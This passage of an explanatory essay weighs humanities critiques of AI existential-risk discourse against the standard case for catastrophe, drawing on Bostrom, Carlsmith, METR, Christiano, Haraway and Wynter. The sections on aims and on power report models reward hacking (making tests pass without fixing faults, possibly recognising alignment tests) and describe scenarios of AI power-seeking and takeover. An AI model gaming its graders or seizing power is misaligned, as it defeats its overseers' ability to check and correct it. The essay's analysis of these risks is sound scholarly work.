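# Humanities critiques of existential-risk discourse about artificial intelligence

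## What the critics and the risk researchers are arguing about

Existential-risk discourse about artificial intelligence consists of the books, papers, statements and policies that treat AI as a possible cause of human extinction or another loss from which humanity could never recover. It took shape among philosophers in the early 2000s and reached a wide public in 2023. Scholars of literature, religion, history, Black studies and philosophy have criticised it for reasons that have little to do with engineering. They argue that fears of AI ending humanity and hopes of AI saving it both repeat an old Western story about what a human being is and where history is heading.

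Critics still quote an exchange from American television in June 2023, just after hundreds of AI researchers, executives and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the transcript, Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI, said that women researchers had warned for years about harms already under way, including discrimination by medical algorithms and false arrests in Detroit caused by face recognition errors. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk from AI, replied that he strongly supported everything Petty had said. He compared making people choose between the two worries to telling them to stop preventing cancer because it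 distracts from preventing strokes. He then said that extinction could come within years and that after it "all these other issues cease to even matter", and immediately called for people to work together. Petty answered that people in AI ethics had never refused to cooperate, and that companies had fired them.

Three years later, in the paper *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used Tegmark's sentence to illustrate how AI safety researchers rank harms. The quotation leaves out his support for Petty and his call to work together, so he seems more dismissive than he was. But the missing context does not answer their objection. They argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism, which was used to justify slavery and colonial rule, already qualifies.

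Tegmark's remark is hard to deny if read narrowly, because nobody can suffer a false arrest if everyone is dead. But it doesn't establish how likely extinction is, or how much effort to move from one problem to another. The reply about who defines catastrophe is no reason to think extinction unlikely, and it is possible to accept both.

### Two meanings of existential risk

In ordinary speech, an existential risk is a risk that every human being dies. The 2023 statement used the term in this narrow sense, since it mentioned only extinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who is one of the field's harshest critics, calls this the "colloquial" meaning in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.) Torres contrasts it with a "canonical" meaning, which comes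 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is much broader.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which nobody has to die. In one of Bostrom's examples, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, uses surveillance or mind control to make its government impossible to overthrow, and permanently halts technological progress. People could go on working and raising children, much as they do in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bostrom cites as a familiar version of the scenario. He still counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity would never reach a "posthuman" condition, a society of beings with far greater mental and physical powers and much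 longer lives. He thought such an outcome much less probable than sudden extinction.

*Homo sapiens* might also disappear without an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. People might, for example, alter themselves so thoroughly that biologists would no longer class them as the same species. Permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is irreparably flawed, and a good future that later falls into ruin. He acknowledges that the last two depend on value judgements, so a critic can reject part of the concept without disputing any forecast about AI.

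Risk researchers do not agree on the definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether the loss that matters is a loss of potential or of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. An event that made the best future far less likely, but still possible, would destroy expected value while leaving potential, in one sense, intact.

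### Transhumanism, longtermism and two research communities

Bostrom's wider definition relies on transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to surpass their biological limits. The philosopher Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, quotes the 1998 Transhumanist Declaration on the prospect of overcoming ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and our confinement to Earth. Someone who finds that prospect unappealing will see less loss in a world that stays as it is, but can still fear extinction.

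Longtermism holds that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. The argument for it rests largely on arithmetic. In his most cautious estimate in the 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people throughout. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The estimate depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Without the assumption about people who do not yet exist, nearly all of the 10<sup>16</sup> lives drop out of the calculation, leaving the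 more than eight billion people now alive. Their lives are also a reason to prevent extinction, so longtermism makes the case for preventing it much larger but is not the only case.

Critics sometimes write as though everyone who works on AI safety were a longtermist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, list that belief among the oversimplified stories that spread when two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, stop talking to each other. AI safety researchers study how to align and secure highly capable systems, and worry about misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), deliberate misuse and loss of control. AI ethics researchers study harms that systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

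According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to institutions that build old inequities into new systems and spread them. But both groups want to know why a model produces a given output, and want people to be able to oversee it.

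The humanities critique is distinct from the ethics side of this divide. Silva and Oduro judge safety research less favourably than ethics research, but they also cite work that criticises AI ethics for the same fault they find in AI safety, applying one Western model of the person to everybody.

### Which humanism the critics attack

The critics usually use "humanism" to mean that model, but the word has other uses. Historians apply it to the Renaissance scholars who revived Greek and Roman learning. Today it also refers to an organised secular ethics, as in Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), which derives morality from the ability of living things to suffer and flourish. In AI policy, "human-centred" has become a general term of approval. Blaszczyk (2025), in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission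 used the phrase "human flourishing" seventeen times in one conversation, and that film studios and AI companies invoke the same values to support opposite positions on copyright.

The critics attack a picture of the human as a single rational subject, essentially the same everywhere, who stands at the centre of history. In *What Is Posthumanism?*, the literary scholar Wolfe (2010) gives a careful version of this complaint. He starts from a stock definition of humanism as respect for the dignity of all people, based on universal human qualities, above all rationality. He says he shares many of humanism's values but objects to the reasoning that supports them. An advocate might argue, for example, that apes deserve protection because they think somewhat as we do. The apes may benefit, but the reasoning adult human remains the standard, and any creature that measures up less well, including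 some people with disabilities, is no better off. Ferrando adds that, historically, the scale that placed humans above animals also ranked humans against one another and put women and enslaved people, among others, at the margins of the human.

Wolfe concedes that using one word for so many thinkers is bound to be a little reductive. A risk researcher could fairly ask who holds the view in this pure form today.

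Posthumanism is the critique of that picture. The name causes confusion because transhumanists use "posthuman" for the enhanced beings who might come after us. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, describes critical posthumanism as a continuing examination of humanism and of what it means to be human, and insists that it does not look forward to the replacement of the human. Ferrando attributes the confusion partly to timing, since both movements emerged around the late 1980s and early 1990s, and both regard the human as changeable. But transhumanists want more of the reason, autonomy and mastery that humanists prized, which is why Ferrando endorses the label "ultra-humanism" for their position and Wolfe calls their ideals "quite identifiably humanist". Bostrom would not object to this humanist ancestry, since his own history of transhumanism goes back to the Renaissance,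 according to *A More Persistent Posthumanism*, a review of Wolfe's book.

### The critics and their central claim

The critics come from different disciplines. Literary and media scholars such as Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods read the founding texts of existential risk alongside other writing about the end of the world. Critics in Black studies draw mainly on Sylvia Wynter, who used "Man" to name a Western, bourgeois model of the human that is treated as the whole species. The feminist theorist Donna Haraway had earlier attacked stories of a lost origin and a final salvation. Philosophers examine the concepts, while historians and scholars of religion look for precedents in Christian prophecy, colonial expansion and eugenics.

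The critics share the claim that stories of extinction by AI and stories of salvation by AI have the same plot, in which the hero is the rational mind, rising from animal beginnings towards mastery of nature. In the hopeful version, the rise ends in superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, which people either build or become. In the fearful version, superintelligence arrives with the wrong aims and wipes out humanity.

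Schuster and Woods describe superintelligence as both the goal and the danger in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot. They also note that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk mentions only intelligent life, not humans or animals, and complain that he understands intelligence in a thin, scientific way. His 2013 paper weakens this last charge. He writes there that intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient, and his example of a ruined future is a rich world of machines without consciousness. Still, he defines "humanity" by intelligence, and the critics are right that this was a choice.

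### Origin, social effect and truth

Even if the critics are right about the shared plot, that does not settle whether AI is dangerous. The literature often confuses three questions about a belief: where it came from, how it affects society, and whether it is true. For example, the belief that an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone may descend from Christian expectations of the last days by way of science fiction. It may also make AI companies look powerful and draw money away from research on racial bias. The belief could still be true, and it could be false even if its origins were respectable and it had no social effects.

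Answering these questions takes different kinds of evidence. Historical work can establish who took an idea from whom. Theory and close reading can identify what a text assumes, for instance that "potential" means growing control over nature, and readers can then decide whether they agree. Finding out what effects a belief has requires studying people. Fieldworkers can observe how researchers talk and what their institutions reward, and surveys and experiments can test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Counts of papers measure what a field publishes but are a poor guide to motives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who analysed 3,555 papers, leave the question of whether the safety and ethics communities could come together to sociologists and anthropologists.

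Evidence for or against existential risk from AI has to come from how AI systems behave, how capable they become, and whether each step holds in the argument that leads from machines surpassing people to a catastrophe that deserves priority.

The origins of a belief bear on its truth in one kind of case. If whatever caused the belief would have caused it whether or not it was true, then the fact that people hold it is not evidence for it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It removes one reason to accept the belief without showing that the belief is false, and it has little force against anyone who has independent reasons to accept it.

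Torres is one critic who does separate the questions, and rejects the wide sense of existential risk because it presupposes a universe full of digital posthumans, which Torres considers a narrow Western fantasy. But Torres writes in the Truthdig article that people should of course care about extinction, since they and everyone they love would die. Torres once found the arguments for that danger somewhat convincing, but gave them up because nobody had described a plausible way for an AI to kill every person on Earth. That objection is about mechanisms, and its strength does not depend on transhumanism.

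## The standard case for catastrophic risk from AI

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe comes in many versions, and the people who make it disagree about dates, mechanisms and odds. Most versions rely on the same five premises:

1. Capability: developers will build AI systems that surpass people at most of the mental work that gives people control over events.
2. Aims: developers cannot reliably give such systems the aims they intend.
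3. Power: some systems with unintended aims will gain power that people cannot take back.
4. Harm: the result will be catastrophic, and could be human extinction.
5. Priority: preventing this deserves priority over many other good causes, starting before the danger is obvious.

The first four are predictions, and the fifth is a judgement about what to do. The case for acting doesn't require each prediction to be probable, but it does require a large enough chance that all four come true. Someone who is almost certain that one of them is false can therefore reject the argument, while someone who only doubts each of them still has to estimate that chance.

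An "aim" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate people, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* The standard case is mainly about misalignment. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate this from misuse and from systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through institutions even if no single system misbehaves.

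The standard case developed over sixty years. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explained why it might not be docile. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, such as turning the world into paperclips, and that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and keep itself running. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied the argument to the way companies now make AI. Developers grow these systems through training rather than designing them piece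 by piece, so Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody can choose the systems' aims, and that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They present catastrophe as the expected result, whereas Bostrom had presented it as a danger to plan for.

### Capability

AI systems already beat most people at many tasks in programming and mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks how far that ability extends with a measure called the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

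METR (2026) calculated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The faster rate amounts to roughly tenfold growth a year, up from roughly threefold.

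A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained, and that the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

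Work that calls for judgement is harder for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) raises a similar doubt by comparing task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the use of their own products. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

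The best reason to expect rapid gains anyway is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR investigated this at the AI company Anthropic, with access to confidential data. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted.

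Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, then estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress in AI depends on better methods and on more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress means that methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

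research output = √(labour × experimental computing power),

so doubling or tripling output with the same computers requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster research also need not lead to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

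The capability premise is much harder to dismiss than it was two years ago, but it may be stronger than the argument needs. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that fall well short of surpassing people at everything can be hard to control if organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

### Aims

Developers train a modern AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write aims into it. The score comes from a person, a program or another AI model, all of which make mistakes. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, a model makes software pass its tests without fixing the fault. If the grader misses the trick, training strengthens that behaviour just as it would have strengthened a real repair.

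Better graders would catch more tricks, but developers still could not tell from scores alone whether a model aims to help people or to get high scores. Both kinds of model will behave alike as long as helping people earns high scores. They would behave differently only when the two aims require different actions, and by then the model may be in use.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, raised this worry in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he thinks that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He told the audience that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in *Driverless*, Wells, 2026). In an interview published the same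 month (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Reward hacking is common enough that METR screens its own test runs for it, flagging suspicious runs and then having several people review them. It also occurs outside tests of skill. Cotra (2026) recounts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026 in which models behaved in ways their developers had not intended. Cotra adds that a good result on an alignment test is hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to game that test too.

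Still, cheating on a task is very different from holding a lasting aim and pursuing it against human opposition. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and on its own alignment tests. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

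In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

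If they are right, current doubt about the aims premise is largely doubt about capability. It will fade as models improve, unless evidence about the models' aims replaces it.

### Power and harm

An AI with the wrong aims does little lasting damage if people can switch it off. The usual reason to fear that they could not comes from Bostrom, who argued that a capable planner may try to secure money, computing power and continued operation because they are useful for almost any aim. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and on the limits people place on it, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist correction.

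Writers on the subject describe two ways people might lose control. One is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems gain a decisive advantage before institutions can respond. Christiano's Toronto definition is consistent with this scenario but doesn't specify how fast the takeover happens. Under this definition, AI systems would pursue their own goals and run events on Earth much as humans do now, and even a US president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

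Catastrophe could also come gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens, and the economy, culture and the state can drift away from those interests without any attack or conspiracy. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a related scenario in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate and reinforce one another until society can no longer absorb a shock. These accounts depend less on the aims premise, since each system might do roughly what its owner wants and the overall result could still be one that nobody chose.

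Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and many technological trends have reversed. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, attributes the omission to technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society adjusts. This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth slide into powerlessness. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because opposition can fail or come too late, and Jedlička himself thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict. The objection also has less force against a sudden takeover, which leaves little time to organise.

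The harm premise can also refer either to death or to loss of power. Grey and Segerie call harm "catastrophic", as opposed to existential, when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between existential outcomes such as extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but could never regain control of their future.

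They argue that extinction needs a separate argument. People live in many places and in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Torres's demand for a plausible mechanism applies to this step. Christiano more modestly thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. He considers a takeover terrible even if people survive it.

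A prediction that AI will disempower humanity is easier to defend than a prediction that it will cause human extinction, but whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends more on values. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if everybody died, whereas a comfortable life under the rule of machines is a loss only given some view of what human beings should be and do.

### Multiplying the premises

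The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six steps and estimates the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have come true.

| Step | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI with advanced skills that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
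| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

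The first two steps correspond roughly to the capability premise, the third to aims, the fourth and fifth to power, and the last to harm. The priority premise has no row, because whether to act on a 5% risk is not itself a matter of probability. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The estimates are degrees of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a single outcome cannot show that 5% was the right figure. The product is also sensitive to changes in the estimates that are not obviously unreasonable. Raising the third, fourth and fifth steps to 60%, 80% and 60% gives about 14%, while lowering them to 20%, 50% and 20% gives about 1%.

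Splitting the argument into steps can also mislead. Each step's probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true, and someone who forgets this may set the later probabilities too low, which makes their product too low as well. A single chain of steps leaves out other routes to catastrophe, including misuse and gradual disempowerment. On the other hand, a long list of steps can hide a weak one behind the apparent precision of the rest.

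Estimates like these are more useful for locating disagreements. Someone who now regards the first two steps as settled and keeps Carlsmith's other estimates gets about 10%. To get 1% instead, they would have to say which later step they think is much less likely than he did.

In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take active steps to prevent it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Because of that condition, the three-year figure is partly a warning about what companies might do. If they heed it and no takeover happens, the forecast will not have been wrong. Neither of Christiano's figures is a probability of extinction, and neither is Carlsmith's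 5%.

### Two versions of the priority premise

Even a sizeable risk deserves priority only if the stakes are high and effort can reduce it. Risk researchers give two arguments that the stakes are high, and they count different people's lives in each.

The first version counts the more than eight billion people alive today. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save over 80 million of them in expectation. This argument doesn't depend on a particular view about the far future. It compares work on AI risk with work on disease, war or poverty by how much good a given effort would do for people who already exist. It holds only if the risk is substantial and the effort makes a real difference. The estimate would also have to change if the likely catastrophe is disempowerment rather than death, because most of those 80 million people might survive.

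Only the second version of the argument requires longtermism. It also counts the trillions or more people who could live if humanity survives, so very small probabilities are enough to make the case. Bostrom values a cut in existential risk of a millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives when future people are included. Among people now alive, the same cut saves only about 80 lives in expectation. Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone also relies on concern for later generations.

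So an objection to longtermism defeats the second version of the argument but not the first, present-day version, provided the risk is near the levels that Carlsmith or Christiano suggest. If the risk is closer to one in a million, the present-day version is weak and the argument depends on future people. How much longtermism matters to the case therefore depends on the first four premises, and critics who want to show that it is essential have to argue about those too.

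### Dissent within AI research

The most substantial recent dissent from people who study AI and AI policy accepts much of the capability premise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised when METR's models did poorly on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

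Their position also bears on the priority premise. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would help against misuse and gradual disempowerment as well as a misaligned system, and people can invest in it without first settling how likely a takeover is.

Christiano's disagreement with them seems to be about whether an AI needs society's cooperation to become dangerous. If its power comes from wide use in firms and governments, slow adoption gives people time. But in the interview with Patel he argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it. Organisational delay should also matter least at an AI company, because the people who build the tools are the first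 to use them. METR's finding about Anthropic therefore counts somewhat against Kapoor and colleagues on AI research, but it is little evidence of how fast AI will change hospitals, courts or armies.

Disagreements about existential risk are often about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, an interview series that leans towards science and technology. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired conclusions from the two sides, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs. The differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree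 about matters such as how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

Values may still matter here, and critics from the humanities may be right to examine them. Koçak and colleagues also recorded whether speakers stated their premises or left them implicit. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts, but left implicit more than 40% of their value judgements and nearly as large a share of their definitions. Guests who agree that extinction is unacceptable have little reason to discuss what they mean by "humanity" or what would make its future a good one, and looking for disagreements between them will miss an assumption they all share.

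## Theory: humanist origin stories and Sylvia Wynter's account of "Man"

Much of the humanities critique depends on the idea of an origin story. One early source for this idea is Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1991), first published in 1985 as "Manifesto for Cyborgs". Haraway used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine familiar from science fiction and military research, to attack the origin stories she found throughout Western thought, including that of her fellow socialists and feminists.

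For Haraway, an origin story in the Western, humanist sense depends on a myth of "original unity, fullness, bliss and terror". People begin as part of a whole and have to separate from it to become themselves. Her main examples are psychoanalysis, in which the child must break away from the mother, and Marxism, in which workers lose control of labour that was once their own. Following Hilary Klein, she adds that the separation grows into domination of women and nature. A promised end appears in nearby passages, though not in the definition. In one, Frankenstein's monster hopes that his maker will restore the garden by building him a mate. Later in the essay, in a passage reproduced as *Haraway Part 9*, she describes Western origin myths "with their longing for fulfilment in apocalypse".

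The cyborg has no place in this plot because it was never innocent. Haraway calls cyborgs the "illegitimate offspring" of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and adds that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. Her cyborg "would not recognize the Garden of Eden", so it has nothing to regain. She therefore places it "outside salvation history", the Christian account of history as a passage from the Fall to redemption. She also sees in the cyborg the West's dream of "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency", which she considers worse, and asks readers to keep both views in mind. The second view fairly describes the posthuman that many transhumanists hope for.

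Stories about AI fit Haraway's definition only in part. They promise an end, either good or bad, but a lost unity is hard to find in them. Good and Bostrom begin with limited creatures who become more intelligent, and nobody in their account is trying to return to an earlier state. Haraway distrusted apocalyptic plots but still worried about real weapons. She wrote during the nuclear arms race, and praised the Livermore Action Group for trying to convert the laboratories that produced the tools of "technological apocalypse".

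Csicsery-Ronay (1998), in *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink*, credited Haraway with demolishing some of the most cherished oppositions of Western rationalism. But he also found in her work a "feminist utopian dream" of global networks working for justice and ecological health. His subtitle is "The Salvation Story of No Salvation Story". If a promise to free people from salvation stories is itself a salvation story, having that plot can't be enough to discredit a view.

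### Stories that justify authority

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, focuses on what origin stories do for the people who tell them. She draws on Bronisław Malinowski's fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea between 1915 and 1918. The islanders told of ancestors who had emerged from the ground at particular places, and these stories justified their own claims to the land. Malinowski called such a story a social charter. Schmer-Galunder argues that Silicon Valley has charters too, among them the story that "AI will either save or kill us all". Founders who cast themselves as visionaries also claim the authority to decide what gets built.

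She thinks the story that AI will either save or kill humanity comes from much older tales in which people create a conscious being that then serves them or rebels. In her view, this origin may explain why "doomers", who expect disaster, and "accelerationists", who want faster development, both treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable and disagree only about the result.

The point about authority is plausible. Someone who says they are building the most dangerous technology in history is also saying that governments had better listen to them. As a description of risk researchers, though, the account has problems. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would be a strange demand if they thought it inevitable. The standard case also doesn't need a conscious machine. And the ancestry is uncertain. Schmer-Galunder starts with the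 Greek myths of Talos and Pandora but concludes that mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English was probably the main influence, although one of her own examples is a Czech play, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*

She does show that different origin stories would lead people to ask different questions. Aboriginal songlines, which tell how ancestral spirits sang the world into being, still divide responsibility for particular areas of land among the people with ties to them. A technology industry guided by a story like that might first ask who has to look after what it builds.

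### How a society defines the human

Sylvia Wynter's long essay *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003) gives the fullest account of how a story comes to be mistaken for fact. It examines how Western Europe came to treat its own idea of a person as the definition of humanity, and mentions artificial intelligence only in passing.

Drawing on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Wynter argues that language and the brain evolved together and made humans a "self-representing species". We are animals, but we also learn from stories what we are and what a good person is. She adopts the biologist James Danielli's hypothesis that talk of good and evil activates the brain's systems of reward and punishment. If he is right, a society's story about itself shapes what its members want and fear.

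Wynter takes the idea of a "descriptive statement" from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who compared the way the body preserves its physical characteristics with the way a person preserves a sense of who they are. She extends the comparison to societies. In her account, each society has a descriptive statement, a working answer to what a human being is, and its schools and sciences tend to keep that answer in place. Her example is the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's account of growing up in Martinique, where the French colonial curriculum presented Africa and Black people so negatively that Black children learned to be anti-Black.

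Wynter calls knowledge that supports a descriptive statement an "adaptive truth-for" the society that holds it. Medieval astronomy is her best example. The Church taught that human beings were fallen, so the earth had to be motionless at the centre of the universe and made of baser matter than the heavens. Because the ground feels still, everyday experience seemed to confirm the whole scheme, including the rank of celibate clergy above everyone else. People had built that ranking themselves but credited it to God. Following the anthropologist Maurice Godelier, Wynter thinks all societies do something similar, and that ours credits evolution and the "Invisible Hand" of the market.

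### From the Christian to Man1 and Man2

In Wynter's history, Western Europe changed its descriptive statement of the human twice. Pico della Mirandola's fifteenth-century *Oration on the Dignity of Man* set out the first change by retelling Genesis without the Fall. In Pico's version, God places Adam at the midpoint of creation and lets him choose whether to sink to the level of the beasts through his passions or rise to that of the angels through reason. Wynter calls the resulting human "Man1", a rational subject of the state. He proves his worth by mastering himself and obeying the law, whereas a medieval Christian would have sought redemption through the Church.

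The new definition soon helped Spain seek a legal right to land in the Americas. Church doctrine allowed Christians to take land from "Enemies of Christ" who had refused the Gospel, but no apostle had ever reached the Americas, so the people there could not have refused it. Spanish jurists instead argued that some people are slaves by nature, an idea the Scottish theologian John Mair had taken from Aristotle. In a dispute of the 1550s, the humanist Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that human sacrifice proved that the Aztecs lacked natural reason. The missionary Bartolomé de Las Casas replied that the sacrifices came from mistaken reasoning, since people who sincerely took their gods for the true God would see sacrifice as a duty. In Wynter's account, Sepúlveda's side won. Europeans ranked Indigenous Americans below themselves on a scale of reason and put enslaved Africans lower still, between humans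 and apes.

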